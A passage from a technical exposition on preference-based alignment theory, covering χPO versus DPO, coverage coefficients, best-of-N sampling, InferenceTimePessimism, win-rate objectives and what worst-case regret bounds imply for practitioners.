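The expression in brackets is at most e²/(4β), however far π̂ is from the data. Setting β = e/(2√C_avg(π)) makes the whole bound 2e√C_avg(π), which depends on the coverage of the comparator but not of the learned policy. For comparison data, the same argument applies to differences in reward.

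Under a KL penalty, the policy multiplies each response's data probability by an exponential function of its learned reward. Under a chi-squared penalty, the multiplier is linear in the learned reward and is zero for responses below a threshold. In the two-prompt example with β = 0.005, this policy gives the overrated response a share of only 0.003%, always gives a₀ on the first prompt, and has an average shortfall below 0.00001.

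χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a response by log(π/π_ref), and χPO changes this to π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that DPO uses to express rewards through the policy. With n comparisons, the shortfall against a covered comparator is at most of order

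V · e^(2R) · √( C_avg · ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

where R is the range of the true reward, V limits the differences in reward that a policy in the class Π can express, and δ is the allowed failure probability. In this formula, e is the base of the natural logarithm.

The class Π must contain the best policy for the penalized objective, which amounts to assuming that a reward class contains the true reward. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 when R = 1 and about 22,000 when R = 5. The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, which the developer doesn't know. A β chosen without knowing the coverage still gives a guarantee, but with C_avg in place of √C_avg. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

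### Preferences that no reward explains

All of this assumes that people's comparisons follow a reward function. People may instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No response is then best, and a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find such a policy.

The theorem uses two preference models, and the learner knows that one of them is true. In both, an unbeaten policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 2. But for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the models some rival policy beats the algorithm's output at least 53% of the time on average. This is a minimax lower bound, so adding a penalty cannot avoid it. A policy is unbeaten only if no rival beats it, including rivals whose responses are missing from the data.

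An iterative version of χPO works under a stronger coverage assumption. Roughly, for every policy, the data must cover some response strategy that does nearly as well against that policy as any other strategy could.

### Testing chi-squared regularization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarization dataset, using a model with a billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives percentage win rates against a baseline, with standard errors over three runs. For both methods, a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

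| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO's performance collapses under a weak penalty, while χPO's does not. But at the same β, χPO has a stronger penalty because it adds another term to the KL term, so the experiment partly compares more regularization with less. At DPO's usual setting (first row), the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO is harder to overoptimize, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

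### Choosing among samples

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model only at inference time. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the earlier example, where one output in a thousand is bad and the reward model overrates it, best-of-N returns a bad output whenever the sample contains one. This happens about 1% of the time for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000.

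Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first ask what any method can achieve with an imperfect reward model and unlimited samples. They prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret against some comparator is at least

¼ · e · √C_avg

where C_avg is at most a chosen value of 16 or more. If the comparator has C_avg = 100 and the reward model's mean squared error is 0.0001, the bound is 0.025. Sampling more responses can't lower it, because the samples contain no new information about the true reward. This lower bound has the same form as the chi-squared guarantee of 2e√C_avg and is smaller only by a factor of eight.

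Best-of-N can fall short of the optimal rate. It raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most N, so the resulting policy's coverage coefficient is at most N, and the reward model's errors can increase the regret by up to about e√N. A small N limits this increase, but the samples may not include the good responses. With the best N, the regret is of order (C_avg · e²)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. For e = 0.001 and C_avg = 10, omitting constants, this is 0.022, compared with 0.003 for the optimal rate. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't improve on this e^(2/3) dependence in general. But if the largest coverage ratio is also moderate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves nearly the optimal rate.

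Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the samples to estimate the threshold of the chi-squared policy, then accepts or rejects responses so that the output approximately follows that policy. Drawing more samples improves the approximation without weakening the penalty. In the example with one bad output in a thousand, the chi-squared policy with β = 0.05 gives a bad output 1.1% of the time, however large N is.

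In their experiments with a small reward model and N = 8,192, best-of-N reduced the language model Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on grade-school math by 5.6%. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-N and 12.4% for the new method, and many of the other differences were not significant either. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers used its best β but a fixed N for best-of-N. They suspect that the method gained little because every answer was either right or wrong. The best policy's average and largest coverage ratios are then equal, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N does well in that case.

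*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) changes the goal to the win rate, the probability that the chosen response has a higher true reward than an ordinary one. It measures the reward model's error by ε, the share of pairs of ordinary responses that the model ranks wrongly, with ties counting half. For win rate, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

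Coverage does not disappear from the result. The best achievable regret in win rate is of order

min over M of [ Mε + the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the data policy's ]

If the comparator's coverage coefficient is 10 and the reward model misranks one pair in a thousand, the regret is at most of order 0.01, but with a coefficient of 1,000 the bound may guarantee nothing. Best-of-N still overoptimizes when N is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the samples. With M = 10, the share of bad outputs in the running example stays near 1% however many samples the learner draws.

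The win rate counts a response that is slightly worse than its rival the same as a disastrous one. Sriraman and Block show that a small ranking error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward. They argue that if people only ever compare responses, the numerical reward may have no meaning of its own. This argument is reasonable for style, but not for tasks where a rare output can cause great harm.

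Other methods adjust the sampling. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) changes the temperature of the reference model and calibrates the weights of an ensemble. It reports less overoptimization in visual question answering and math reasoning, without a loss in performance. These results show that the method works on the tested tasks, but any method that only reprocesses the same reward information is still subject to the bound of ¼ · e · √C_avg.

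| Way out | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker comparator | Nearly the return of any covered policy | Better policies outside the data may go unnoticed |
| Stronger reward class | Predictions for unlabelled responses | Possibly high regret if the true reward is not in the class |
| New labels | Information that the old labels lack | Between one label and exponentially many |
| KL penalty | Fast rates for the penalized objective | Overoptimization or lost reward on the original objective |
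| Chi-squared penalty | Single-policy guarantee without an explicit confidence set | A β that depends on unknown coverage, and a weaker comparator |
| Win rate as the goal | Tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal | The size of a loss no longer counts |

### What worst-case bounds say about practice

Practitioners may object that nobody trains models on worst-case problems. These problems contain hidden groups of states or responses whose rewards were chosen to mislead, while real reward functions are more regular. The experiments give this objection some support. Ordinary DPO matched χPO at its usual setting, and best-of-N often did as well as a method with a better guarantee.

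The objection is right that a given task may not be one of the hard problems. The reward model's errors may fall on responses that training does not push the policy toward. The true reward may also follow simple patterns that a neural network learns, even though nobody can state them as an assumption.

The bounds rule out regret guarantees derived from average error alone. Suppose a developer measures a root mean squared error of 0.01 on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This does not establish that the optimized policy has low regret, because the same error can occur in environments where regret is high. If all the developer knows about coverage is that C_avg is at most 10,000, the bound of Huang, Block and colleagues allows no regret guarantee below 0.25. More held-out data would make the error estimate more precise but would not lower that limit. A guarantee of low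 regret needs something more, such as a coverage assumption, a restriction on the reward or labels from the optimized policy.

Labels from the optimized policy are often the easiest of these to obtain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, 400 labelled outputs give the policy's average reward with a standard error of at most 0.025, whatever data the reward model was trained on. But a failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs has only a 33% chance of appearing among those 400. This test also measures the policy's return, not its regret, so it can show that the new policy is better than the old one but not how far it falls short of the best policy.
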